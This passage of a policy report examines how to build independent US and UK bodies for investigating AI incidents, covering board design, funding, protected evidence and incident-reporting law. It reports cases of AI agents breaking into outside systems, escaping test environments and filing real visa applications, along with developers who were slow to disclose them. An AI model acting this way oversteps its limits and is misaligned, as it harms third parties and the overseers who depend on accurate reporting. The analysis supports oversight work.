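The first American attempt to copy the NTSB for computer security drew on little of this history. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the Biden administration had the NTSB in mind when it created the Cyber Safety Review Board to write detailed reports on major cyberattacks. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*, the board started work in February 2022 and brought together experts from government and industry. But it was established by executive order, was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and had no power to demand evidence.

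Congress had several chances to put the board into statute. In April 2023 DHS sent it a draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which would have done so while keeping the board in the department. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a January 2024 hearing on what the board had achieved and what remained unsettled. In February, DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a paper from the Atlantic Council think tank, argued that the board needed the right tools and structure because the incidents it studied would become "more complex and contested". After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in July 2024, Representative Ritchie Torres planned his own bill to write the board into law, MeriTalk reported.

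None of this had produced a law by January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed the board's members. They were in the middle of an inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese government that had broken into American telephone companies. The administration did not have to ask Congress first, and no statute required anyone to appoint successors. In May 2025, four Democratic senators wrote to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose predecessors had created the board, asking for it to be re-established (summarised in Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025).

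### Three bills from 2026

Senator Edward Markey's bill would create the body most like the NTSB, a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with five members, its own technical staff and the power to subpoena witnesses (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Markey introduced the bill in September, after models run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into outside systems. He argues that the companies have too much control over what the public learns about these events and little incentive to disclose their own failures.

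Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The board would work out how to test whether a model poses a serious risk to national security or public safety, and would write best practices for developers. It would not conduct investigations, and enforcement would be handled outside the board. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. If a developer didn't, the Attorney General could seek at least $100,000 a day from it after giving it a week to comply.

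Representative Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Torres, a Democrat, proposed the third bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on November 18. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, it would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that defends civilian government networks. The board would look for the causes of major incidents without regulating anyone or assigning civil or criminal liability.

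| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's board | Warner's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Executive order | Statute | Statute |
| Place in government | Separate agency | Inside DHS | Separate entity that coordinates with the Commerce Secretary | Inside NIST |
| Who chooses the members | President, with the Senate's consent | Secretary of Homeland Security | President, with the Senate's consent | Five officials; the Commerce Secretary also picks the outside experts |
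| Length of term | Five years | Two years for outside members | Five years | Up to three years, renewable once |
| Most members from one party | Three of five | No limit | Three of five | No limit |
| Subpoena power | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The ROOT CAUSE Act would place its board inside CISA, whose work the board might have to investigate. CISA issues binding orders to civilian agencies about network security, and in June it told them how to prioritise fixing software flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. A companion bill would have CISA help agencies secure the AI agents on those networks. If one of the agents later caused a serious breach, the board would have to ask whether CISA's orders and advice had been good enough. The Air Safety Board was in much the same position in 1938, as an independent investigator within the regulator.

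Markey avoids this, though the coordination with the Commerce Secretary could become a weakness. The Commerce Department houses CAISI, and in June it used export controls to force Anthropic to disable a model. A board investigating a failure of federal oversight might well have to investigate the department. Coordination is harmless if it means sharing schedules and avoiding duplicate requests to companies, but a duty to agree the scope of an inquiry with the Secretary would remove much of the independence that the board's separate legal status is meant to secure.

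### Appointing and dismissing members

When the president nominates members and the Senate confirms them, both must approve each member. How much this limits the president's choice depends on which party controls the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won a 56–44 Senate majority in the November elections, so from January a nominee with only Republican support would fail. That makes it harder to fill a board with loyalists, but it may also leave seats empty while the two sides argue.

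A limit on party membership caps the majority's seats but doesn't guarantee the minority any. Markey's proposal would allow no more than three of the five members to come from one party, so three Republicans and two vacancies would satisfy it. The Federal Trade Commission has a similar limit, which didn't prevent President Trump from dismissing both of its Democrats in March 2025 and leaving only Republicans in office.

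The five-year terms of NTSB members are supposed to outlast the president who appointed them. By statute, the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in May 2025 Trump dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, who sued. The Supreme Court has since ruled against a dismissed Federal Trade Commission member in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which leaves such limits on removal with little force. A court might still uphold them for a board that only investigates and does not sue companies as the trade commission does, but it would be unwise to design a new board on that assumption. If the limits don't hold, a five-year term sets only the maximum time a member can expect to serve before needing another appointment.

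A statute does not protect the members of a purely advisory board either. In late April 2026 the president dismissed all the members of the National Science Board, who serve six-year terms. Congress created the board in 1950 to govern the National Science Foundation. The Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) called the dismissals part of a pattern of firing scientific and medical advisers. The statute does preserve the board itself, so its seats, duties and legal powers still exist, unlike those of the Cyber Safety Review Board, and a later president can fill the seats without going back to Congress.

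Warner's bill takes a less obvious route to dismissal. The bill provides for removing a member who breaks the conflict-of-interest policy, which is reasonable. But every member also needs a top-secret clearance, and the Commerce Secretary decides whether someone "should be restricted" from classified information. Anyone whom the Secretary restricts has to leave the board. There are good reasons to keep an unreliable person away from secrets, but the bill sets no standard for this decision and provides no appeal, so a Secretary who wanted to be rid of a troublesome expert could probably use it. (The members themselves would at least elect the chair and approve replacements when seats fell vacant in mid-term.)

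Congress could protect the head of an advisory or inquiry body without enforcement powers from dismissal by the president by placing the body in the legislative branch. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. A regulator could not be set up this way, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, which rules out fining a developer or halting a model. But in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court accepted that people whom Congress appoints may gather and publish information, as congressional committees do. A body in the legislative branch would be more exposed to party politics in Congress, and the executive branch might resist its demands for documents. None of the three bills takes this approach, but it deserves more attention after *Slaughter*.

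### Members with a stake in the outcome

Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them work for a developer, used to work for one, or own shares in one. A board that excluded all of them would have trouble judging the evidence. Warner's bill therefore reserves places both for experts affiliated with developers and for experts who aren't. Members would have to disclose their financial and employment ties publicly and stay out of any vote from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit".

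With so few developers, it is hard to say what counts as a direct benefit. A Google employee voting on a harsh finding about OpenAI gains nothing directly, though Google might win customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board faced this problem when it reviewed a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service in 2023. Its deputy chair, Google executive Heather Adkins, rightly recused herself from that review, but on an AI board most of the industry members might have to recuse themselves in most cases.

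Full-time members who give up their jobs and shares, as on the NTSB, avoid much of this conflict. They are also harder to recruit, since good AI engineers earn far more than a government salary. It seems best to keep people with current industry ties off the board and have them give evidence instead, so that they supply expertise without voting on the conclusions. Conflicts are harder to prevent among technical staff. Markey's board would employ engineers, malware analysts and specialists in digital forensics, some of whom would presumably hope to work for a developer later.

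### Money

The NTSB has a modest, inexpensive protection for its budget requests. When it sends one to the president, it must send a copy to Congress at the same time, and no other agency may insist on reviewing the request first. The president can still propose a smaller sum, but Congress will know what the board said it needed.

The US Chemical Safety Board shows that this kind of protection does not guarantee funding. The board investigates explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, has up to five members with five-year terms, and cannot fine anyone. Congress created it in 1990 with the NTSB as the model, and the law likewise bars other agencies from reviewing its budget requests before Congress sees them. The board did not start work until 1998 because it had no operating money for years.

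The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed abolishing the board, starting in its 2018 budget, but Congress kept funding it. A board created only by executive order, rather than by statute, would probably have disappeared the first time. But an organisation with a few dozen people and about $14 million a year has trouble keeping good investigators while the White House is proposing to close it. By the summer of 2020 the board was also down to one member and had a backlog of unfinished investigations. The president hadn't needed to dismiss anyone, because terms ended and members left without being replaced. In 2025 the administration proposed closing the board again.

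An AI board would be just as exposed, and its costs would be less predictable. A serious inquiry might need enough computing power to rerun a model's behaviour thousands of times, and staff who can interpret the results. An annual budget for salaries and travel wouldn't cover that, and borrowing the developer's computers would make the board dependent on the company it is investigating. Congress could fund the board for several years at a time, or give it a reserve to draw on after a major incident. Industry levies could also provide funding, as long as no company can reduce its payment because it dislikes a report.

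Support staff also affect a body's independence. CISA managed and paid for the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members had other jobs. Part-time members who rely on another agency's employees have to trust much of what that agency tells them, including how many employees it can spare.

### Opening an inquiry

The NTSB must by law investigate civil aviation accidents, so no one decides whether a particular crash is too embarrassing to examine. The Cyber Safety Review Board's agenda depended much more on its superiors. Under the executive order, it met after certain major incidents, or when the president or the Secretary of Homeland Security wanted it to.

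The same order directed the board to begin with the Russian intrusion, discovered in 2020, that used SolarWinds software to get into federal agencies. The board instead examined a flaw in Log4j, a sensible subject because companies all over the world used that software. The change doesn't prove that anyone was hiding something. But DHS was also a victim of the SolarWinds intrusion, and a review would have had to examine how well the department had protected itself and everyone else. Because the board answered to DHS, it was poorly placed to dispel suspicions about why it hadn't conducted that review.

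The ROOT CAUSE Act would have the board publish its criteria for choosing incidents and open an inquiry by majority vote. This is better than waiting for a minister to order an inquiry, but it lets the majority decline to open one. After the CrowdStrike outage, Torres had told MeriTalk that the federal government should have "an automatic process" for investigating such events. He was right, and his new bill would be stronger if it listed events the board had to investigate, such as a model escaping from a test environment and entering another organisation's systems. The board could still decide by vote whether to investigate other incidents.

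### The limits of the mandate

A board can investigate only what its statute covers, and the definitions in Markey's bill leave some doubt about the board's scope. Johnson reports that the board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, the industries and services on which a country depends. ExecutiveGov describes a somewhat wider mandate that includes other non-federal systems but gives priority to those supporting critical infrastructure. Under the narrower reading, a developer could argue that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the board's remit, because a website that hosts AI models isn't obviously critical infrastructure.

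Foreign victims are another difficulty. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of this in August but, according to Australia's prime minister, did not tell his government until September 10, when it emailed a general inbox. The people who could explain the delay all work for an American company, but the portal was neither a US government system nor part of American infrastructure. A definition based on where the model was running, or on which company was running it, would cover cases like this.

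Other parts of the mandate are well chosen. The board would study near misses, with a voluntary, anonymous reporting system. It would also examine gaps in federal oversight, so it would routinely look at the conduct of regulators. An investigator limited to companies would have had to leave the FAA out of the Potomac report. The bill would also keep the board's work separate from regulatory reviews and enforcement and bar it from assigning legal fault, which affects what witnesses are willing to tell it.

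### Controlling publication

Recipients can still find an unpublished finding useful, but they can also ignore it without much embarrassment. Markey's bill would require public reports with findings and recommendations after each investigation. No federal agency may review the Chemical Safety Board's reports before they go to Congress, a further protection that would suit an AI board.

Reports on AI incidents will contain secrets, such as unrepaired software flaws or details of how a model got around its safeguards. Someone has to remove these, and the board is the safest choice, under criteria set out in the law and with a deadline. Warner's bill would let the Commerce Secretary make a similar decision about meetings. He could close a session that involved classified information, sensitive vulnerabilities or "proprietary business information". In this industry, the last category could cover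 nearly everything a developer would prefer not to discuss.

### Temporary inquiries in the UK

Britain has no permanent board for AI incidents, but a minister could open an inquiry into one tomorrow. The Inquiries Act 2005 lets ministers do this for events that have caused, or could cause, public concern. The chair can demand documents and testimony, and it is a criminal offence to refuse without a reasonable excuse. The inquiry has no power to determine anyone's civil or criminal liability. (With an American developer, whose staff and records are mostly in California, those demands would be hard to enforce.)

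The minister keeps a great deal of control. He appoints the chair, sets the terms of reference, funds the inquiry, and can restrict public access to hearings and evidence. He can end the inquiry before it reports, but must first consult the chair and must give Parliament his reasons. He normally publishes the report and may withhold parts of it in the public interest. This much ministerial control is odd in a law often used to examine the government. While the law was passing through Parliament, Lord Saville, the judge who led the inquiry into the Bloody Sunday shootings in Northern Ireland, objected that the power to restrict evidence would seriously damage an inquiry's independence.

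In practice, a determined chair can resist the government. Prime Minister Boris Johnson appointed Heather Hallett, a retired judge, to lead the inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2023 she demanded his unredacted WhatsApp messages from the Cabinet Office, which refused and took her to court. The High Court sided with her. Her statutory power to demand documents mattered, and it probably also helped that she was at the end of her career and did not need another government appointment.

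Temporary inquiries avoid the gradual underfunding that the Chemical Safety Board has suffered, but each one has to find offices, staff and procedures after the event. They can also take years. The Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in June 2017, and the inquiry published its final report in September 2024. An AI inquiry over the same period would have begun before the first GPT model and reported well after GPT-4. A permanent board can send an engineer to preserve logs within days, which is especially valuable when the evidence is digital and the company may routinely delete it. An inquiry under the Inquiries Act would be better for a catastrophe with political causes, where a country wants a long public examination of its own government.

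### The evidence on trust and quality

Most of the evidence that legal independence improves findings comes from individual cases. The Potomac investigation is a good example, because the NTSB listed the regulator first in its statement of cause. But the NTSB also has experienced staff, strong legal powers and half a century of practice as a separate agency, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the result.

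The Cyber Safety Review Board's legal position was about as weak as it could be, yet its 2024 report on the email intrusion was blunt about Microsoft, one of the government's most important suppliers. It found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Strong members and a supportive department were evidently enough for one good report. The effects of the board's weak legal position are clearer in the SolarWinds review it never produced and the Salt Typhoon inquiry that was abandoned, because the decisions that mattered in both cases were made above the board. Legal independence may therefore affect which inquiries happen, and whether they finish, more than it affects their quality.

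Trust in an inquiry depends on the people who run it as well as the statute. Britain's inquiry into child sexual abuse lost its first two chairs in 2014, before either had really started work, because survivors objected to their links with establishment figures whose conduct the inquiry might examine. Nobody had shown that either woman was biased. The family of Pat Finucane, a Belfast solicitor whom loyalist gunmen murdered in 1989 with the collusion of state agents, refused for years to accept an inquiry under the 2005 Act because ministers could control the evidence. Yet when the government announced an inquiry under the same Act in 2024, the family welcomed it.

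Independence also protects a board from people who might have good reasons to intervene. In January 2015, at a late-night public meeting in California, the Chemical Safety Board voted two to one to give its chair more power and to close three long-running investigations. He had already faced complaints about slow reports and his treatment of staff. The board belonged to no department, so no cabinet secretary could step in. Members of Congress from both parties pressed for his removal, and he resigned that March. The ROOT CAUSE Act's provision for regular congressional oversight would help with such problems if the committees review how the board is run and leave its findings alone.

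## How separation affects what people disclose

Even an investigator with secure funding and a fixed term depends on witnesses, who often have good reasons to keep quiet. An engineer who explains how she misconfigured a test environment may lose her job, and her employer may face a lawsuit or a fine. To encourage honest accounts, many countries legally limit how they can be used against the people who give them. Protected evidence means statements or reports that the law keeps out of lawsuits, prosecutions or enforcement. A regulator can offer the same protection, but witnesses then have to trust the agency to ignore what they have told it.

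### Confidential reports in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1975 the FAA set up a programme to collect reports of such near misses, and promised not to punish most of the people who sent them. Pilots and controllers still hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA, which had no power over them, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

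A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, sends NASA a form. NASA's analysts may phone her with questions. They then return the strip of the form with her name on it, and remove identifying details before the report goes into a public database. The FAA's regulations forbid it to use these reports in enforcement, except for reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

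The FAA may still learn of the mistake from its own radar records. It can then record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she sent her report within 10 days and the violation was inadvertent. She loses this protection if the mistake showed a lack of competence, or if the FAA had found another violation by her in the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a particular reason to report mistakes that the FAA might discover anyway.

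### What the legal shields cover

Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), nobody may use any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil action for damages over a matter mentioned in it. The board's regulations apply this ban only to the report that contains the board's conclusions, so lawyers can use the investigators' factual reports. Investigators can testify about what they found, but they can't give their opinions on the cause. The ban doesn't apply to prosecutions or FAA enforcement, and the NTSB publishes many of its interview transcripts. If the Potomac case goes to trial, the families' lawyers won't be able to use the board's statement of probable cause, but they will be able to use much of the evidence behind it.

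The statute mainly keeps courts from treating the board's findings as verdicts. This helps investigators, because companies would dispute every sentence of a report that could make them pay damages, but it does little to reassure a frightened witness.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, maintains international standards for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and requires countries to keep it separate from proceedings over blame. Countries must also not release witness statements or cockpit recordings for other uses unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to the current and future investigations. Because of that exception, investigators cannot honestly promise witnesses complete secrecy.

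DHS combined several of these protections in its 2023 draft law for the Cyber Safety Review Board. The draft would have barred the use of any part of a board report as evidence in a suit for damages over the incident. Companies that volunteered documents or testimony could have kept those submissions out of court and regulatory proceedings, and regulators could not have acted against them on information that came solely from the submissions. Subpoenaed evidence would have had none of this protection, which would have given companies a good reason to cooperate early.

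However, the draft let the authorities use the content of a submission to pursue anyone suspected of committing the incident, as long as they didn't disclose the submission itself. That makes sense for an ordinary hack, where the witness is the victim and the suspect is an outside criminal. But when a developer's own AI agents do the hacking, the developer is both the main witness and a possible suspect. An AI board that copied this clause would give the developer the weakest protection, even though it would need the developer's evidence most.

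### England's "safe space"

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, gives witnesses unusually strong protection. It began work in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022. HSSIB can enter hospitals, take documents and compel staff to answer questions. Their answers stay in a "safe space", and disclosing them without authority is a criminal offence.

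The Act allows some exceptions. HSSIB can disclose material to address a serious and continuing risk to patients. Others can apply to the High Court for disclosure, and the court must weigh the interests of justice against the harm to investigations if staff become less willing to talk. A nurse can describe how she gave a fatal dose without expecting her employer to read the transcript, but HSSIB could still warn others if she revealed that the same faulty model of pump was in use on other wards.

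In July 2025, Penny Dash, who reviewed patient safety for the government, recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them or close their services. The government adopted the plan. Dash reasonably complained that too many organisations were giving hospitals more recommendations than they could act on. The investigators would form a distinct branch of the CQC and could keep their legal protections.

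But the nurse would then be talking to an employee of the organisation that can prosecute her hospital. American pilots were in a similar position in 1975, and the FAA's promise didn't satisfy them. The investigators would also have to judge their own employer's inspections.

### Whether protection increases reporting

Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment and newspaper headlines if they reported their own mistakes, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Parliament then guaranteed them confidentiality, along with immunity for incidents they reported within 72 hours. The immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drink or drugs. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who described the change for the Danish air traffic service, counted more than 900 reports in the first year. This before-and-after comparison has no control group. The same law also made it an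 offence not to report, so the protections and the legal duty to report probably both contributed to the increase.

Research on American environmental law helps to separate the two effects. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. It waives the entire punitive part of the fine if the company found the violation through systematic checks, and 75 percent of it otherwise. It can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined which facilities used this policy and found that they were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

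In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed to the EPA with those the agency found itself. Companies mostly disclosed minor matters such as missing paperwork. A rise in reports is therefore weak evidence that protection has brought serious incidents to light. An AI reporting office would need to check whether the incidents that journalists and victims discover also appear in its confidential files.

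### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a company might decide whether to disclose an incident. Suppose a developer's model has broken into another company's computers and nobody outside the developer knows. If the regulator finds out, enforcement will cost the developer $20 million, and damage to its reputation will cost another $5 million. If the developer has hidden the incident, it will also pay a concealment penalty of $30 million. There is a 20% chance that someone discovers a hidden incident.

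Reporting costs a company 20 in enforcement and 5 in other costs, for a total of 25. Silence costs 0.2 × (20 + 5 + 30) = 11 on average, so a company that cares only about money stays silent. If the law removes 90 percent of the enforcement cost for companies that report, reporting costs 2 + 5 = 7, which is less than 11, so the company reports.

The drawback is that an incident now costs the company 7 instead of 11, so the company has less reason to spend on prevention. Lawmakers could instead leave enforcement alone and punish concealment more severely. But then the concealment penalty P would have to satisfy 0.2 × (25 + P) > 25, so P would have to exceed 100, or five times the enforcement cost of the incident.

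| Arrangement | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Company's choice | Expected cost of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11 | 25 | Silence | 11 |
| 90% of enforcement cost removed | 11 | 7 | Report | 7 |
| 75% removed | 11 | 10 | Report | 10 |
| No protection, concealment penalty of 110 | 27 | 25 | Report | 25 |
| 50% removed, chance of discovery 0.4 | 22 | 15 | Report | 15 |

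Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the general principle in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A company that reports should pay about what it would have paid on average by staying silent, so that it has a reason to report but saves little by doing so. In the example, a discount slightly above 70 percent achieves this. In practice, no regulator knows these numbers, so any discount will probably be too large or too small.

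The last row of the table seems the most useful for policy. When discovery is more likely, a smaller discount is enough, and an incident costs the company more than it did before anyone offered protection. The example also leaves out the benefit to other developers, who may avoid the same mistake by reading the report. That benefit could justify some loss of deterrence.

### The objection that shields protect wrongdoers

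Victims may reasonably object to a company escaping punishment by confessing. The usual response is to protect what someone tells the investigators but leave the underlying facts available to everyone else.

After a vintage jet crashed onto a road during the Shoreham Airshow in England in August 2015, killing 11 people, the police asked the High Court for evidence held by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The court released film from cameras in the cockpit, but not the pilot's statements to investigators, whose questions he was legally required to answer. The statements, unlike the film, existed only because of the investigation. Prosecutors could still put the pilot on trial for manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

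After an AI incident, protection would cover an engineer's admission that she switched off a network filter to save time, but not the log showing that someone switched it off at 2:14 a.m. or her messages to colleagues that night. A victim could still sue, and a prosecutor could get a warrant for the log.

Evidence that prosecutors find only through a protected statement is harder to deal with. In 1987 Congress made Oliver North, a former White House aide, testify about secret arms sales to Iran, after promising that prosecutors would not use his testimony or anything derived from it. A jury convicted him in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced the trial witnesses. An AI board that gave every engineer such wide immunity could accidentally ruin prosecutions. Protecting only the statement itself reassures witnesses less, but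 it seems the better rule for most inquiries. The Justice Department could approve wider immunity in the rare case where an essential witness invokes the constitutional right to silence.

### What AI developers have to report

A more basic problem is that most AI reporting laws don't clearly cover the incidents that have happened. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident in California's law. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from the start of 2027, but with a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

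The EU's definition is also uncertain. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but Fischer and Presta note that the AI Act arguably didn't require this report, because the attack caused no death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, perhaps rightly. But a lawyer advising another developer will notice that OpenAI was investigated after making a report it perhaps didn't have to make, to an agency that can fine it.

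In November, Governor Gavin Newsom presented a plan to extend California's disclosure law to losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). In the same week, the state's attorney general announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. Both steps are defensible, but developers would have to disclose more just as they see that disclosure might lead to a lawsuit.

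A policy brief by Zaheed Kara, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, appeared in September 2026. GovAI, a research organisation, makes seven recommendations:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
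5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbors, which are limited protections from legal consequences.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already suggested a safe harbor in 2024, under which regulators would protect developers from liability arising from their reports. GovAI's more cautious version, a pilot, suits the evidence better because nobody knows how much protection would persuade a developer to report, and a temporary scheme is easier to correct.

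### The federal demand of October 2026

The White House has asked developers for incident reports without offering clear protection to those that report. During a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) counts one visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on October 8, and the department said it had processed none of the applications.

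The Super Intelligence Force then announced that developers had a national security obligation to disclose incidents and repair the harm. It also expected full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24's Polish report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But Aydogan notes that the statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement, and no federal statute clearly required such reports.

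Clayton, who heads the task force, has since said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). In the same interview he asked for candid discussions with companies. One office will find it difficult to police companies and also have candid discussions with them. In November the Justice Department announced a unit that organises its criminal and civil enforcement on AI and is also its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force (the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). A developer therefore has to assume that what it tells the task force may reach prosecutors.

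The administration has also discussed legal relief, though accounts differ on who would get it. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that members considered how critical infrastructure providers could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, likewise writes about companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. But Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, describes 12-month limits on liability as a way to get AI companies to report. The relief seems more likely to be meant for victims. A bank could then safely report that an agent had broken into its network, but the agent's developer would still be exposed to liability.

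In the worked example's terms, the October demand left the enforcement cost unchanged and added a concealment penalty of unknown size. Anthropic reported the visa applications anyway, perhaps partly because someone might have found them in the State Department's records. CNA reports that other disclosures came weeks or months late, and some came only after independent researchers had discovered the incidents.

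### A bill that combines a duty with a shield

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about events such as a model evading human oversight or gaining unauthorised access to a system. Failure to report could cost up to $2 million a day. In return, nobody could use a developer's report against it in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and no government could use the information in the report to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. The developer would still be liable where someone could prove liability from independent information.

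This goes well beyond the NTSB's protection, but it covers only cases against the developer, so a prosecutor could apparently still use the report against an engineer named in it. The Secretary could also use the information to prevent a risk to national security. Such an exception is necessary because a government that learns of an imminent attack has to act. But the Commerce Department also cited national security in its June order against Anthropic, and losing a model could cost a developer far more than a fine.

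In addition, Commerce would both receive the reports and impose the penalties. Anthropic's draft bill has a similar weakness. Developers would report to the department that could ask a judge to halt their models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would be safer to send reports to a separate office, as the FAA did with NASA, and let that office pass on urgent warnings. Markey's proposed board, with its voluntary and anonymous reporting system, could do this for near misses.

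Moran would require reports of some near misses, but only if luck or an outsider prevented the harm. If the developer's last safeguard stopped a dangerous agent after three others had failed, the event might not count as a near miss under this clause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a much wider definition, which doesn't depend on what prevented the harm. Applied literally, that definition could produce more reports of blocked attempts than an office could handle.

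Three federal agencies took a middle course in voluntary guidance published on October 16. They define a near miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an agent breaking its operator's controls, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This would include the agent that only the fourth safeguard stopped. It would be sensible to require reports of actual breaches and the most serious near misses, and to accept reports of other near misses through a confidential voluntary channel.

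Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the developers that have already agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with each other through a private channel. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear. Under a similar agreement between airlines, TWA's pilots might have learned about the mountain, but the FAA wouldn't have learned that the approach instructions were confusing.

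### Making discovery more likely

Several of GovAI's recommendations would help more by making silence riskier than by offering protection. If victims could trace an agent to the company running it, that company would have little to gain from hiding an attack. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI identified its own agents four days later. Employees can also make concealment harder. Connecticut's frontier AI rules focus on internal channels for reporting risks and on whistleblower protection, according to Tam's *United States*.

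Evidence also has to survive until somebody asks for it. If a developer deletes its logs, the only record of what happened may be the engineer's protected statement, which neither victims nor prosecutors can use. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the US, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that none fully specifies what must be preserved when someone stops a system. A useful list would include the agents' full transcripts, their network traffic, the exact model version, changes to its safeguards, and the alerts staff received.

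The law would also have to say how long companies must keep their logs. Anthropic's model filed its first visa application in May, but RMF24 reports that the company detected the incidents only at the end of September. If the company had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have lost the record of that first application by then.

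## Investigating with the help of the company under investigation

The people who best understand an aircraft's fuel system usually work for the company that built it. After a crash, investigators need their knowledge and the company's records, even though the company may be at fault and will probably be sued. The NTSB brings the company's engineers into the investigation but draws the conclusions itself. AI developers also hold the logs after an incident and employ most of the people who can read them, but so far they have been able to decide how much an outside investigator sees.

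### The NTSB's party system

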